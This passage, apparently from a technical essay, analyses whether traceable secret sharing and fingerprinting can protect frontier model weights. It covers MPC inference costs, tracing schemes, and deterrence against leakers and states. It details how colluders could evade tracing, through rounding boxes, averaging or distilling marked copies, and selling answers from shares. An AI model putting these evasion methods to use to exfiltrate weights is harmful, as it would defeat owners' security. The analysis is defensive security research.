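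Storage rules the protocol out in any case. For each one-bit table entry, the published protocol gives every server a 4-kilobyte share with 128 pairs of strings. That comes to 16 kilobytes per gate, or about 57 petabytes per server for 3.5 trillion gates. A designer could probably shrink this, since five servers can Shamir-share a single bit using three-bit numbers, which would need three pairs of strings instead of 128. Each server would still have to store about 1.3 petabytes, and the tracing proof would have to be redone for the smaller shares.

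The tables also work only once. If the client reused the masks for a second prompt, the servers could compare the masked bits and see which ones had changed, so she would need new tables for every token. The protocol hides the client's input but not the circuit, so the model's weights would have to be part of the input. For every token, the owner would send each server seven gigabytes of freshly masked weights on top of the tables. The protocol proves that traceable computation is possible, but it is impractical for a language model.

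### What inference on shares costs without tracing

Secret-shared inference is already slow without tracing. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) compares the published results of 62 systems that run language models and similar networks under cryptographic protection. Many use secret sharing, and others use homomorphic encryption, which lets a single server compute on encrypted data.

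The table below combines their figures with those of Dong and colleagues and of Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*. SIGMA and BumbleBee are earlier systems that Das's group included:

| System | Parties | Model | Time per token | Traffic per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | 3 servers | 7 billion weights | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB |
| SIGMA | 2 servers and a dealer | 7 to 13 billion | 23 to 38 seconds | 12 to 19 GB, plus 255 to 419 GB of keys |
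| BumbleBee | Customer and provider | 7 billion | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB |
| FuseFSS | 2 servers and a dealer | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion | 1.1 seconds | 0.8 GB, plus 11.9 GB of keys |

These rows don't form a ranking. Of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems, Das and colleagues found only one whose results they could compare directly, because the systems in the other pairs differ in what they protect, who must be trusted or which overheads are counted. The times for SIGMA and FuseFSS exclude key preparation. FuseFSS also treats the weights as public by default and hides only the customer's data, although its method can be combined with secret-shared weights.

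PUMA's figures are the most useful for an owner who wants to hide her weights from the servers. Its three servers each had 128 virtual processors and a terabyte of memory. Given a prompt of eight tokens, they took 200 seconds to produce one token and 365 seconds to produce two. The 164 seconds in the table is the time for the second token. At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens would take almost 23 hours and a terabyte of traffic. The traceable tables would add about 28 million times as much data as the servers now exchange for a token.

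SIGMA looks much faster, but its dealer has to supply new keys for every query. Sending 255 gigabytes of keys over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second link takes more than three and a half minutes, several times as long as the computation.

The servers' location also affects these times. Dong's group recommend putting PUMA's three servers with different cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but their test servers were all at Alibaba Cloud, with a 20-gigabit connection and a 0.15-millisecond delay. *Beyond Latency* (2026), which compares the costs of MPC and homomorphic encryption, treats wide-area networks with a 70-millisecond delay as the normal case, because it is hard to guarantee that servers won't collude if they share a location or provider. The effect can be large even for a small model. FuseFSS ran BERT-base, which has 110 million weights, in 1.15 seconds on its test machines,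 but Ma's group estimate that it would take almost ten seconds over a fairly fast wide-area link with a delay of only 4 milliseconds.

Das's group found that the largest model anyone had run under full cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024. The record has not grown since, except for one mixture-of-experts model that uses only a fraction of its 16.4 billion weights for each token. Models without such protection have passed a trillion weights. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), most tests still use models no larger than BERT. For a model with 405 billion weights, Das's group project that PUMA's method would take 2.6 hours per token, and that SIGMA's would take more than six minutes per token and need 4.9 terabytes of keys for each query.

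### Too few servers to trace

The fast systems also have very few servers. PUMA splits every value so that any two of its three servers can recover it. The only coalition below the threshold is therefore a single server. Two colluding servers have the weights, and no tracing scheme for shares applies to them. In FuseFSS, the two servers openly exchange masked values and the dealer knows the masks, so one server and the dealer can recover everything, just as the two servers can. The main theorem of Goyal and colleagues requires a threshold of at least 4, so it covers none of these systems.

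Larger groups are possible. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested neural networks with 11, 21, 31 and 63 parties, using a version of Shamir's scheme that packs several values into one polynomial. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for language models whose traffic grows linearly with the number of parties, rather than quadratically as in earlier protocols with the same protection against active cheaters. Systems like these have more room for coalitions below the threshold, but they use their shares in ways that are incompatible with the existing tracers.

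### Secret points and public points

Boneh and colleagues' tracer for Shamir sharing identifies leakers by the points at which their shares evaluate the polynomial, so these points must be random and secret, but MPC normally uses public ones. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which party i holds the pair (i, P(i)), so everybody knows that the third server's point is 3.

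The servers need to know each other's points when they multiply shared values. Each server multiplies its shares of the two values, which gives a point on a polynomial of twice the degree. To reduce the degree, each server typically deals new shares of its result at the other servers' points, which it can't do without knowing them. The servers then combine the shares they receive using interpolation weights. A trusted dealer might be able to prepare suitable random numbers for secret points in advance, but such a protocol would need its own security proof.

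Computing on shares with secret points would be useful because computation changes the value of a Shamir share but not its point. An intermediate share would therefore identify its holder as well as the original share does, at least if the box outputs the complete intermediate value. None of the papers discussed here proposes this, and it is an inference from how the two techniques work.

With only a few servers, public points may be good enough to find out who leaked. Take the earlier example again, with points 1 to 5, a threshold of 3, the prime 11 and a box from the holders at points 2 and 5. Suppose the box accepts only the share at point 3. The tracer feeds it two different values there and calculates the inverse of the change, which is 2. Since the points are public, it can work out what this number should be for every possible pair of leakers:

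| Suspects | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 5 | 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result | 1 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Only the holders at 2 and 5 fit. With three or four servers, there are even fewer groups to check. As with shares in storage, this fails if the box tests its result before answering. It also produces no evidence for a judge, since anyone can name a public point.

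### Arithmetic modulo a power of two

Many inference systems don't use evaluation points. PUMA calculates modulo 2⁶⁴ for most models, and FuseFSS and *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) also use powers of two, which suit ordinary processors. Every number except 0 has an inverse modulo a prime, but even numbers have none modulo a power of two. For example, 2 has no inverse modulo 256 because no multiple of 2 leaves a remainder of 1. Interpolation divides by the differences between points, and with two holders and the secret at 0, at least one of these differences is even. Shamir's scheme therefore doesn't work modulo a power of two without a larger number system, and neither does a tracer that inverts differences and looks for roots.

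PUMA uses replicated secret sharing. The owner splits each value into three numbers and gives every server two of them. For the secret 5, modulo 256, the numbers could be 201, 40 and 20:

- Server A holds 201 and 40.
- Server B holds 40 and 20.
- Server C holds 20 and 201.

Suppose server A sells a program that contains the sum 241, takes the missing number as input and outputs the total. The total is correct only when the input is 20. The owner knows how she split the secret, and A is the only server without 20, so she can tell that A built the program.

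Convincing a judge is harder because A isn't the only one who could have written the program. The owner could have, since she knows all three numbers, and so could servers B and C, who hold 201 and 40 between them. Replicated sharing puts every number on two servers, so A holds no number that only it knows. An extra identifying string wouldn't help because A's program doesn't need to contain it. This conclusion is also an inference from how the shares are built, but it applies to any system that uses replicated sharing on its own.

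Goyal and colleagues' masked tables avoid both difficulties because a circuit of AND gates can simulate any kind of arithmetic, but the tables take up petabytes.

### Weights that must be easy to use

Secret sharing with snitching fits inference even less well. It produces evidence because it is impractical for colluders to reconstruct the secret inside MPC, but inference servers have to use the weights inside MPC for every token.

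Suppose an owner locks her weights behind hash puzzles. Her servers can't run the model until somebody solves the puzzles on an ordinary computer, and whoever solves them gets the weights. If she gives the servers ordinary shares too, so they can start work, colluders will ignore the puzzles and pool those shares. The puzzles could protect a sealed backup, or a model that nobody is supposed to run before its release date, but not a model in service.

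Faster inference doesn't automatically break the puzzles for such a backup. FuseFSS, for example, speeds up rounding and the curved functions that neural networks use, but other operations make hashing slow. The conflict is with the purpose of the service, because any form of the weights that lets honest servers compute without leaving evidence also lets dishonest servers do so.

### Selling answers instead of weights

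Servers that hold a model in shares can profit from it without reconstructing it. They can accept a secret customer's prompt in shares, run their usual protocol, and send back shares of the answer, which the customer combines into text. The weights remain in shares throughout, so an investigator has no reconstruction box or decoder to seize.

Dong's group assume that large cloud companies won't collude. Protection against active cheating, as in SMASH, doesn't remove the need for such an assumption, because servers working for a secret customer can follow the protocol exactly. In one version of Qiao and colleagues' quantum scheme, parties that behave honestly during reconstruction receive publicly verifiable proofs that they did so. A similar record of official queries would clear the servers of misconduct in those queries but would contain nothing about the secret ones. Ma and colleagues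 suggest that operators control access, limit the number of requests and check answers where the service releases them. These measures restrain customers, but colluding servers can bypass them.

The 2021 definition doesn't cover the secret inference service, which is an MPC protocol that a collector runs with the servers. In that definition, Trudy's functions act on what each server, or each group of fewer than t servers, has seen. Goyal and colleagues leave collectors who run MPC protocols with the servers to future work.

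An investigator could pose as a customer and send prompts, but the answers wouldn't tell her which servers had produced them. In PUMA, any two of the three servers have everything they need to produce an answer, and the answer is the same whichever two they are. Even in a system that needs every server, an answer could equally come from a stolen copy of the complete model. She also can't expect the text to show that the servers used MPC. In one test, PUMA produced the same words as the ordinary model for more than 20 tokens. Even if small rounding differences did reveal MPC, they wouldn't show who had used it.

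She might do better to monitor the servers' resource use. At PUMA's rates, secretly generating a 500-token answer would produce a terabyte of unexplained traffic, which a cloud company's own staff could notice. In a system with a dealer, every query also uses up single-use keys, so an honest dealer who issues keys only for approved queries would know how many queries the servers can run with them. The servers could avoid this limit by switching to a protocol without a dealer, but it would be slower. These checks are inferences from the published designs, which don't propose them as safeguards, and they could at best reveal unexplained activity.

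For now, the main obstacle to such a business is that MPC is slow, and few customers would wait 23 hours for an answer. Colluders who trust one another would rebuild the weights on a single machine and answer in seconds. Those who don't trust one another with a full copy can keep the weights in shares and sell to customers willing to wait.

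## Can tracing cope with the size of model weights and with altered copies?

An owner who finds inference on shares too slow can still use secret sharing to store her model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can stand in for a closed frontier model whose size is secret, because it is one of the largest models that anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the same number of weights for its successor, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the world's largest open model.

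### Terabytes in shares

With plain Shamir sharing, the owner cuts the file into about 98 billion 128-bit blocks and picks a new random polynomial for each. Each holder stores one 128-bit value per block, so each share is as large as the model, 1.56 terabytes. Five holders need 7.8 terabytes in total.

In the Shamir scheme of Boneh and colleagues, each share also contains a secret point. One point per holder can serve all the blocks. A holder at point x stores x once, along with the value of each block's polynomial at x. The polynomials have independent random coefficients, so fewer than t holders still learn nothing about any block, and the tracer can find the leakers' points from a box's answers for a single block. Storing the point once adds 16 bytes per holder, whereas a new point for every block would add 1.56 terabytes, for a total of 3.12 terabytes. The 2024 paper considers only one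 secret at a time, so these conclusions about reusing a point are inferred from how the scheme works.

Each holder's point then has to stay secret for as long as the owner might want to accuse someone. An ordinary reconstruction reveals the points of everyone who takes part, because interpolation requires them, and anyone who has seen Bob's point can use it to frame him. After an official reconstruction, the owner should therefore deal new shares with new points and send every holder another 1.56 terabytes.

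The 2021 scheme of Goyal and colleagues makes shares 256 times as large as the secret, or about 400 terabytes per holder, which would fit on fourteen large hard disks. Dealing the shares is harder, because the MPC protocol between owner and holder has to evaluate a one-way function for each of 12.5 trillion bits. At a thousand evaluations a second this would take 400 years per holder, although the work could be split across many machines. The owner would also have to store all the results, at least 200 terabytes per holder.

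### Sharing only a key

The obvious economy is to encrypt the weights once with a 128-bit key and share only the key:

| Scheme | Share of the weights | Share of the key |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Shamir | 1.56 TB | 16 bytes |
| Boneh and colleagues, Shamir | 3.12 TB, or 1.56 TB with one point for all blocks | 32 bytes |
| Boneh and colleagues, Blakley, threshold of 3 | 1.56 TB | 64 bytes |
| Goyal and colleagues, 2021 | 400 TB | 4 kilobytes |

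The encrypted file can be stored anywhere. Secrecy now depends on the cipher as well as the sharing, but few owners would mind. Shares this small make it practical for the owner to use the 2021 scheme and to deal a new set after every official use.

However, the encrypted file also helps leakers evade tracing. Their box can work out the key, decrypt the beginning of the file, and output the key only if the result looks like model weights. This defeats both 2024 tracers, just as checking a signing key against its public key does.

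Sharing the weights directly doesn't solve this. Boneh and colleagues prove traceability for a secret drawn at random from all possible values, but trained weights are far from random. A box that receives shares for a thousand blocks could check whether its results look like part of a neural network. Of the schemes in the table, only the 2021 one covers boxes that make such checks.

A more basic limitation is that whoever runs the model has to decrypt it first. Unless the owner uses MPC, every machine that answers prompts has the weights in its memory in usable form. Someone who copies them from there needs no shares or key, and the copy contains nothing that came from a holder. One decryption is enough because the file doesn't change, whereas the buyer of a decoder for an encrypted mempool wants to read new messages every day. A buyer of weights might want the next version too, but new versions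 come out months apart, and the colluders can decrypt each one and hand it over as a plain file.

Sharing the key therefore suits a backup, a copy in transit or a model that nobody is running yet.

### Copies that are only roughly right

If a single bit of an encryption key is wrong, the file decrypts to gibberish. Model weights can be changed much more without making the model useless. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists the weights as four-bit numbers, which are already heavily rounded, and others have altered them further. NVIDIA offers a version in a different four-bit format and describes it as ready for commercial use. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores the model's experts, the specialised parts that hold most of its weights, at 2.5 bits per weight, so the model fits on one machine with eight graphics processors.

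A buyer can also fine-tune a stolen model (train it further on new data) or distil it (train another model to imitate its answers). A distilled model can be valuable even if it has no weights in common with the original.

The 2024 tracers assume exact answers. The running example shows what happens without them. The leakers are at points 2 and 5, the secret is 6 and the prime is 11. Suppose their box now rounds every answer down to an even number before giving it out. A buyer with a real share still gets 6. The tracer feeds the box the values 0 and 1 at points 1, 3 and 4, as before:

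| Point fed | Exact answers | Rounded answers | Change | Inverse of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 9 | 0 and 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 and 3 | 8 and 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 and 4 | 8 and 4 | 7 | 8 |

The parabola through (1, 7), (3, 9) and (4, 8) is

h(X) = 3X² + 4

The correct polynomial was zero at 2 and 5. This one isn't zero at any point modulo 11, so the tracer finds nobody.

The list decoder that helps with unreliable boxes is of little use against a box that rounds the weights, because it needs some exactly correct values and a rounding box can be slightly wrong almost every time. A 128-bit block holds 32 four-bit weights. If the box drops the last bit of each weight, the tracer gets the correct change only when each of the 32 rounding errors is the same in both answers, which happens about once in four billion pairs of queries.

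The Blakley tracer has the same weakness. In the earlier example, Anna's box output (6, 6), and the tracer subtracted (5, 1) to get (1, 5), a point on Anna's line. If the box had output (6, 5), the tracer would have got (1, 4), which is on no holder's line.

Tracing may still be possible after rounding. Cryptographers have methods for the "hidden number problem", which involves finding an unknown multiplier from approximate products. A tracer could try these methods after querying the box many times at the same point, but none of the tracing papers discussed here uses them. Having 32 separate errors in every block would also make the problem harder. Rounding alone doesn't defeat the 2021 scheme, which covers boxes that reveal only partial information.

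The simple tracer that feeds the box each holder's real share also works here, because the owner knows her weights and can check whether an answer is close to them. As before, it gives her no evidence that a judge could trust.

### Marking the model itself

Once t holders have recovered the model, they can hand it over without fear of being traced, as they could with a password. But a model, unlike a password, still works after small changes, so an owner could give each recipient a copy with slightly different weights that works equally well. A leaked copy would then show which recipient it came from.

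An early system of this kind was *DeepMarks* (2018), by Chen, Rouhani and Koushanfar, which hides a different codeword in the weights of each recipient's copy. The codewords come from a combinatorial design that still identifies colluders who average their copies. The seven groups of three from the reward scheme for informers are an example of such a design:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 7}, {2, 5, 6}, {3, 4, 6}, {3, 5, 7}

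Suppose there are seven recipients and seven places in the model for marks. The owner assigns each recipient one of the groups, then shifts the weights in that recipient's copy slightly down at the group's three places and slightly up at the other four. If the recipients with {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5} average their copies, their marks cancel at places 2, 3, 4 and 5. The upward shift remains at places 6 and 7 because both copies had it. The owner concludes that the colluders' groups together cover places 1 to 5, and the only two groups that fit inside those places are theirs. With three colluders this can fail, because {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {1, 6, 7} together cover every place.

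*DeepMarks* was tested on small image classifiers. The owner needs the leaked weights to read the marks, and she may not have them if the thief runs the model as a service.

### Secret questions with unusual answers

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses marks that an owner can check by asking the model questions. Each mark pairs a key, a natural-looking phrase of 16 tokens (words or parts of words), with a one-token response. The owner fine-tunes the model to give that response to that key.

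It is hard to add many marks without damaging the model. Random responses are easy to recognise, but the model must be trained to produce text to which it assigns a very low probability. When Nasery's group paired random responses with natural English keys, performance fell significantly after 256 marks. Their own method picks a response that is plausible but uncommon. It ranks the possible next tokens by probability, skips the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to 80%, and chooses at random from the next three. During training, they also mix in ordinary text and pull the weights back towards their original values after every step.

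In this way they put 24,576 marks into Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, without a significant loss of performance. They then fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers. More than 60% of the marks (about 4,900) survived in a model with 8,192 marks, and 77% survived in one with 1,024. Leaving out the measures that protect performance raised the 77% to 97%, but lowered the model's average benchmark score from 61.1 to 58.0.

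Far fewer marks are enough to recognise a model. If M is the number of keys tested and the owner claims the model when more than m responses match, the chance of a false claim is at most

exp(−(2/M)·(m − M/3)²)

The 3 is the number of tokens the method chose each response from. With 100 keys and more than 60 matches, the chance is below one in a million.

An owner also needs many marks because, to prove an accusation, she has to reveal the keys she used, and other thieves can then program their services not to respond to those keys. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that, in the worst case, each mark works only once.

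### Colluders who compare their copies

Owners also need many marks to deal with collusion. Suppose three companies, each with a differently marked copy, together run a pirate service that sends every prompt to all three copies and compares the answers. When the answers differ, the service can return the majority's answer, return the minority's, or refuse to respond. If no two copies shared a mark, refusing would hide every mark.

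Nasery's group therefore give each mark to a random selection of the copies. To trace a service, the owner queries it with every key. Each time the service gives the marked response, every copy with that mark gets a point, and the owner accuses the recipient of the copy with the most points. As with fingerprinting codes, this works only if colluders can't suppress what their copies have in common, which here means that their service must give any answer on which all their copies agree.

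In one experiment with 2,048 copies, each copy had a given mark with probability 0.243. Tracing was nearly perfect against three colluders once there were more than 2,048 different marks, or about 500 per copy. Refusing doesn't protect the colluders, because marks that all three copies have still get through. Each mark has a 0.243³, or about 1.4%, chance of being in all three, so about 29 of 2,048 marks get through. Each colluder's copy scores about 29 points, while an innocent company's copy has only about a quarter of those marks and scores about seven.

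For K colluders among N copies, the guaranteed number of marks grows in proportion to

2^K · K^(K+1) · log(N/δ)

where δ is the chance of failure. The part that depends on K is 648 for three colluders, 500,000 for five and about 10¹⁴ for ten. A code like Tardos's should do better, since its length grows only with the square of the coalition. With the improved constant of 23.79, five colluders among 2,048 copies need about 8,600 marks for an error of one in a thousand, which is within what Nasery's group fitted into a small model. They don't test such a code.

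Russinovich and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model!*, choose which marks the copies share instead of assigning them at random. Every pair of copies shares at least two marks, which takes at least N(N − 1) marks for N copies, or 90 for ten copies and 9,900 for a hundred. If only two copies share a mark, though, three colluders can still hide it by refusing to answer whenever their copies disagree.

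Nasery and colleagues consider their poor scaling acceptable because K colluders have to run K models for every prompt, which soon becomes too expensive. This argument doesn't apply to colluders who average the weights of their copies, because they do the work once and then run a single model. Averaging also leaves each company's private marks roughly a K-th as strong, so many of them may disappear. Nasery's group treat merging as a separate threat and name two earlier groups who proposed it as an attack on such marks. They leave combined attacks, such as collusion followed by fine-tuning, to future work.

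Distillation is probably worse for the owner. The new model learns from answers to ordinary prompts, and nobody would ask the secret questions by chance. Marks hidden in the weights don't carry over either, because the new model has its own weights.

### A different model for each group

None of the work discussed here combines marked models with secret sharing. In principle, an owner could make a separate marked copy for every group of t holders. She would encrypt each copy with its own key and split that key among the group's members so that all of them are needed to decrypt the copy.

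With five holders and a threshold of three, there are ten groups, each with its own copy, and the copies take up 15.6 terabytes in total. Each holder belongs to six groups and stores six short key shares. If three holders collude, they recover one copy, and its marks identify all three, which no scheme for sharing a single secret can do. If four collude, they recover four differently marked copies, so the marks must also survive comparison and averaging.

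The number of copies grows quickly with the number of holders. Ten holders with a threshold of 6 need 210 copies, or 328 terabytes, and the owner has to fine-tune each copy separately. A hundred holders with a threshold of 60 would need more than 10²⁸ copies. The method is therefore feasible only for a few holders, though a company's own weights would most likely have only a few. It has not been tested on a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 350 times as many weights as the Llama model with 24,576 marks.

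A mark shows which copy leaked but not who leaked it. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara open their group's copy with the owner's permission, and it is then run on a hundred machines. If a technician steals it from one of those machines, its marks will implicate Anna, Ben and Clara. The owner could avoid this by keeping a separately marked copy for official use, but if that copy leaked, she couldn't tell which of the people with access to the machines was responsible.

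The holders also have to trust the owner. She made all the copies, so she can leak the one meant for Bob's group and blame them. The traceable schemes prevent this by dealing the shares through MPC. The equivalent for a marked model would be to fine-tune it inside MPC, so that the owner never sees the finished copy. MPC takes minutes to produce one token with a model of seven billion weights, so fine-tuning one with 2.8 trillion is out of reach.

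## Would the risk of being traced deter those who hold shares of a frontier model?

Tracing starts after shares have leaked, so it protects a model only if holders fear it beforehand. Boneh and colleagues accept this and call traceability a deterrent that can't prevent leaks with certainty. A holder who cares only about money will refuse to leak if

r · i · P > G

where

- r is the chance that the leaked shares, or a box built from them, reach the owner;
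- i is the chance that this evidence identifies this particular holder;
- P is the penalty;
- G is what the holder gains by leaking.

A leak can be traced only from the shares or the box. A complete copy of the model isn't enough, because it contains nothing from any holder's share. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, reports that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, has leaked in full, and that such a leak can't be undone.

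The table works through three cases. The 6% comes from the 2021 scheme's guarantee for ten holders and a threshold of six, which was a 34% chance of identifying somebody. If six holders sell and each is equally likely to be the one identified, Bob's own risk is about 6%. All the other inputs are assumptions:

| | Bob and the 100 dollars | Key shares offered for sale | Model used only in private |
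|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, G | $100 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Penalty, P | $1 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Chance that evidence reaches the owner, r | 1% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Chance that it identifies the holder, i | 6% | 90% | 90% |
| Expected penalty, r · i · P | $600 | $135 million | $450,000 |

Bob should turn Trudy down even if only one such deal in a hundred is discovered. In the second case, the threat works as long as r is above 4.4%. In the third, it fails, and the penalty would have to exceed $22 billion to make up for the small chance of discovery.

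A gain of $20 million is plausible. Paying three holders that much would cost a buyer $60 million, less than the reported $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4, a model from 2023.

The third case is also realistic, because a buyer who wants the model for its own use can reconstruct the key, delete the shares and run the model on its own machines without putting anything on sale for the owner to find. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

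The penalty is also limited, because a holder can't lose more than it owns. If Bob's company is worth $10 million, it can lose only $10 million under a contract that sets damages at $500 million. Bob would profit from an offer of $20 million even if conviction were certain, provided that he could hide the money. A deposit is easier to collect than damages but, like rewards for informers, it has to grow with the value of the secret.

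### When the threat is strongest

The schemes are most likely to deter leaks when the holders are rival companies with large assets, each has signed a contract with heavy damages, and the leaked shares would be sold to strangers. Rivals have little reason to trust each other enough to commit a crime together. A company that sells alone sells fewer than t shares, which is the case the tracing algorithms can handle.

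A seller who advertises can't easily tell who is answering. Boneh and colleagues expect the owner or the police to buy the evidence, and in the 2021 paper Trudy may be working for Alice. If one in twenty apparent buyers is an agent of the owner, r is at least 5%, which is enough in the second case. An owner could therefore strengthen the threat by occasionally publishing offers like Trudy's.

A version of Goyal and colleagues' 2021 scheme identifies at least t − 1 sellers and produces evidence against each. This raises i, since a seller can no longer hope that somebody else will be blamed instead. But sellers can lower i again by offering a service instead of a program, because a service can keep a record of earlier queries, and Farràs and Guiot proved that no scheme can trace every box that does this.

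Large cloud companies seem to be natural candidates to hold shares, provided they don't train frontier models of their own. They are rich, they compete, and they would lose customers and owe damages if a leak were proven. Some cloud companies do train frontier models, and they have no need to sell anything because they can study a rival's weights in private. This puts them in the third column.

### Holders who are harder to threaten

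An owner who deals five shares to five subsidiaries of one cloud company has, in effect, a single holder. If the threshold is three, head office can order three of them to pool their shares, and nobody can trace the leak. If head office sells a single share instead, the subsidiary that owes the damages may have few assets, so the owner would need a guarantee from the parent company. An AI developer that spreads shares over its own subsidiaries can't use damages to deter leaks, since it would be paying itself. It could still use tracing to decide which office to investigate.

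Having operators in different countries makes it harder for one government to compel them all, but it also makes them harder to punish. Alice has to win in a court that can reach Bob's assets, using a kind of mathematical evidence the court has probably never seen. If she expects to succeed half the time, the expected penalty in the second case falls from $135 million to $67.5 million, which is still enough to deter him. If Bob's government wanted the leak to happen, the expected penalty may be nothing.

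Tracing deters insiders less directly, because it identifies the company whose share leaked, not the employee who took a bribe to copy it. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Suppose twenty employees could have copied the share and the access logs don't show who did. The company then owes $500 million, but no court can convict any of the twenty on the tracing evidence. The company therefore has good reason to restrict access and keep better logs, which may deter its staff.

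Sharing only a key makes the insider's job easier in one respect, because a key is much smaller than a model. RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders, because copying terabytes is easier to notice or prevent. A key share in the Shamir scheme is 32 bytes long, so an employee can write it on a slip of paper. The buyer still needs the encrypted file, but an owner who relies on the encryption may not guard that file closely.

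Some insiders have no gain to weigh against a penalty. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, lists extortion, seduction and the placing of job candidates alongside bribery. An employee under extortion may face a threat worse than any penalty in the contract, and a placed agent may have left the country before the tracer finishes. The twenty experts at the report's workshop consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious category of threat. They were discussing research ideas, which are easier to pass on in conversation than weights, but a 32-byte number is about as easy to pass on as an idea.

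### States that can reach several holders at once

Both RAND reports sort attackers into five classes by their resources:

| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | $1 million |
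| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources | $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, with state resources | $1 billion |

The state resources include legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states care about most.

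With a threshold of three, an OC5 budget comes to $333 million per holder. A state could order one holder on its own territory to hand over its share, bribe an employee of a second and break into a third. None of the three holders would have decided to leak for profit, so the deterrence condition doesn't apply to them. Deterrence doesn't work against the state either, because it has all the shares it needs and uses the model in secret, so r and i are both close to zero, and no court will collect damages from it.

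RAND's 2024 analysis mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret. It warns that organisations will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. An owner should therefore choose holders so that no single government has legal authority over t of them.

Against a state trying to obtain the shares, secret sharing does more good than tracing. Suppose the state has a 30% chance of obtaining any one share, independently of the others. Its chance of obtaining at least three out of five is then about 16%. But if all five operators run the same software and a single flaw in it opens every server, the chance goes back up to 30%. RAND treats attacks through suppliers as a separate category, so the model's owner should check what the share holders buy from suppliers as well as who owns the holders.

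An attacker may also avoid the shares. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including finding another, less secure copy. Machines that run a model without MPC hold such copies in memory, which tracing does not cover.

### Whose share it was and who took it

A proof from the Shamir tracer shows that somebody knew the secret point in Bob's share, but not that Bob gave it to them. If a thief copied the share from Bob's server and built a box with it, the tracer would produce the same evidence.

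Bob's claim that he was robbed would be hard to dismiss. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. It also mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

Suppose that, over the life of a model, an operator has a 1% chance of selling its share and a 3% chance of having it stolen without noticing. If tracing is equally likely to succeed in both cases, three out of four operators it identifies will be victims of theft, even though the cryptography worked perfectly each time.

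An owner can avoid the question of guilt with a contract that makes the operator pay for any leak of its share, whatever the cause. With the second column's figures, a 3% chance of theft would cost each honest operator an average of 3% · 30% · 90% · $500 million, or about $4 million, which it would have to recover through fees or insurance. In return, the owner gets operators with a strong interest in their own security.

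Such a contract also gives an operator that discovers a theft a reason to keep quiet about it. The owner would want to know, because she could deal new shares before the thief collects enough of the old ones. She could waive the damages for operators that report a theft promptly, but a dishonest operator could then sell its share and report a burglary the next day, so somebody would have to check whether the burglary happened. A RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries counts verification and enforcement among the four foundations of a working compliance regime, and a contract for holding shares would need both.

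Regularly refreshing the shares protects against a thief who collects them gradually, as Boneh and colleagues explain for signing keys. It could also date a leak. If every holder gets a new secret point each month and the owner keeps the old tracing keys, a point recovered from a box shows the month in which the share left Bob's server. Investigators would know which logs to examine, and Bob would have a fairer chance to show that he was robbed. None of the tracing papers proposes using refreshing to date leaks, which is an inference from how the schemes work.

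### How long a proof stays sound

Even the evidence about whose share leaked may not stay reliable. In the Shamir scheme, a judge can trust it only while nobody can reverse the one-way function that hides the holders' points. Anyone who learned to reverse it could frame any holder, and a guilty holder could claim to have been framed.

The owner can reduce this risk by picking a well-studied hash function and replacing it for future shares if doubts arise. She has this choice because the Shamir scheme works with any one-way function, as does one of the two constructions that Goyal and colleagues published in 2025. A large quantum computer could search for a 128-bit point in about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, but longer points would make up for this. The holders' signatures on the tracing key need the same care.

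The Blakley scheme gives the owner less choice, because its protection against false accusations relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, and a large quantum computer could compute them. The second scheme in *A Traceable Threshold Asmuth–Bloom Secret Sharing Scheme* (Leslie and Dutta, 2025) relies on the same assumption. In the Blakley scheme, a break would also endanger the secret, because only the difficulty of discrete logarithms prevents an investigator with the tracing key and t − 1 shares from recovering it.

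In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the weaknesses involve discrete logarithms. They said the American post-quantum standards are unaffected.

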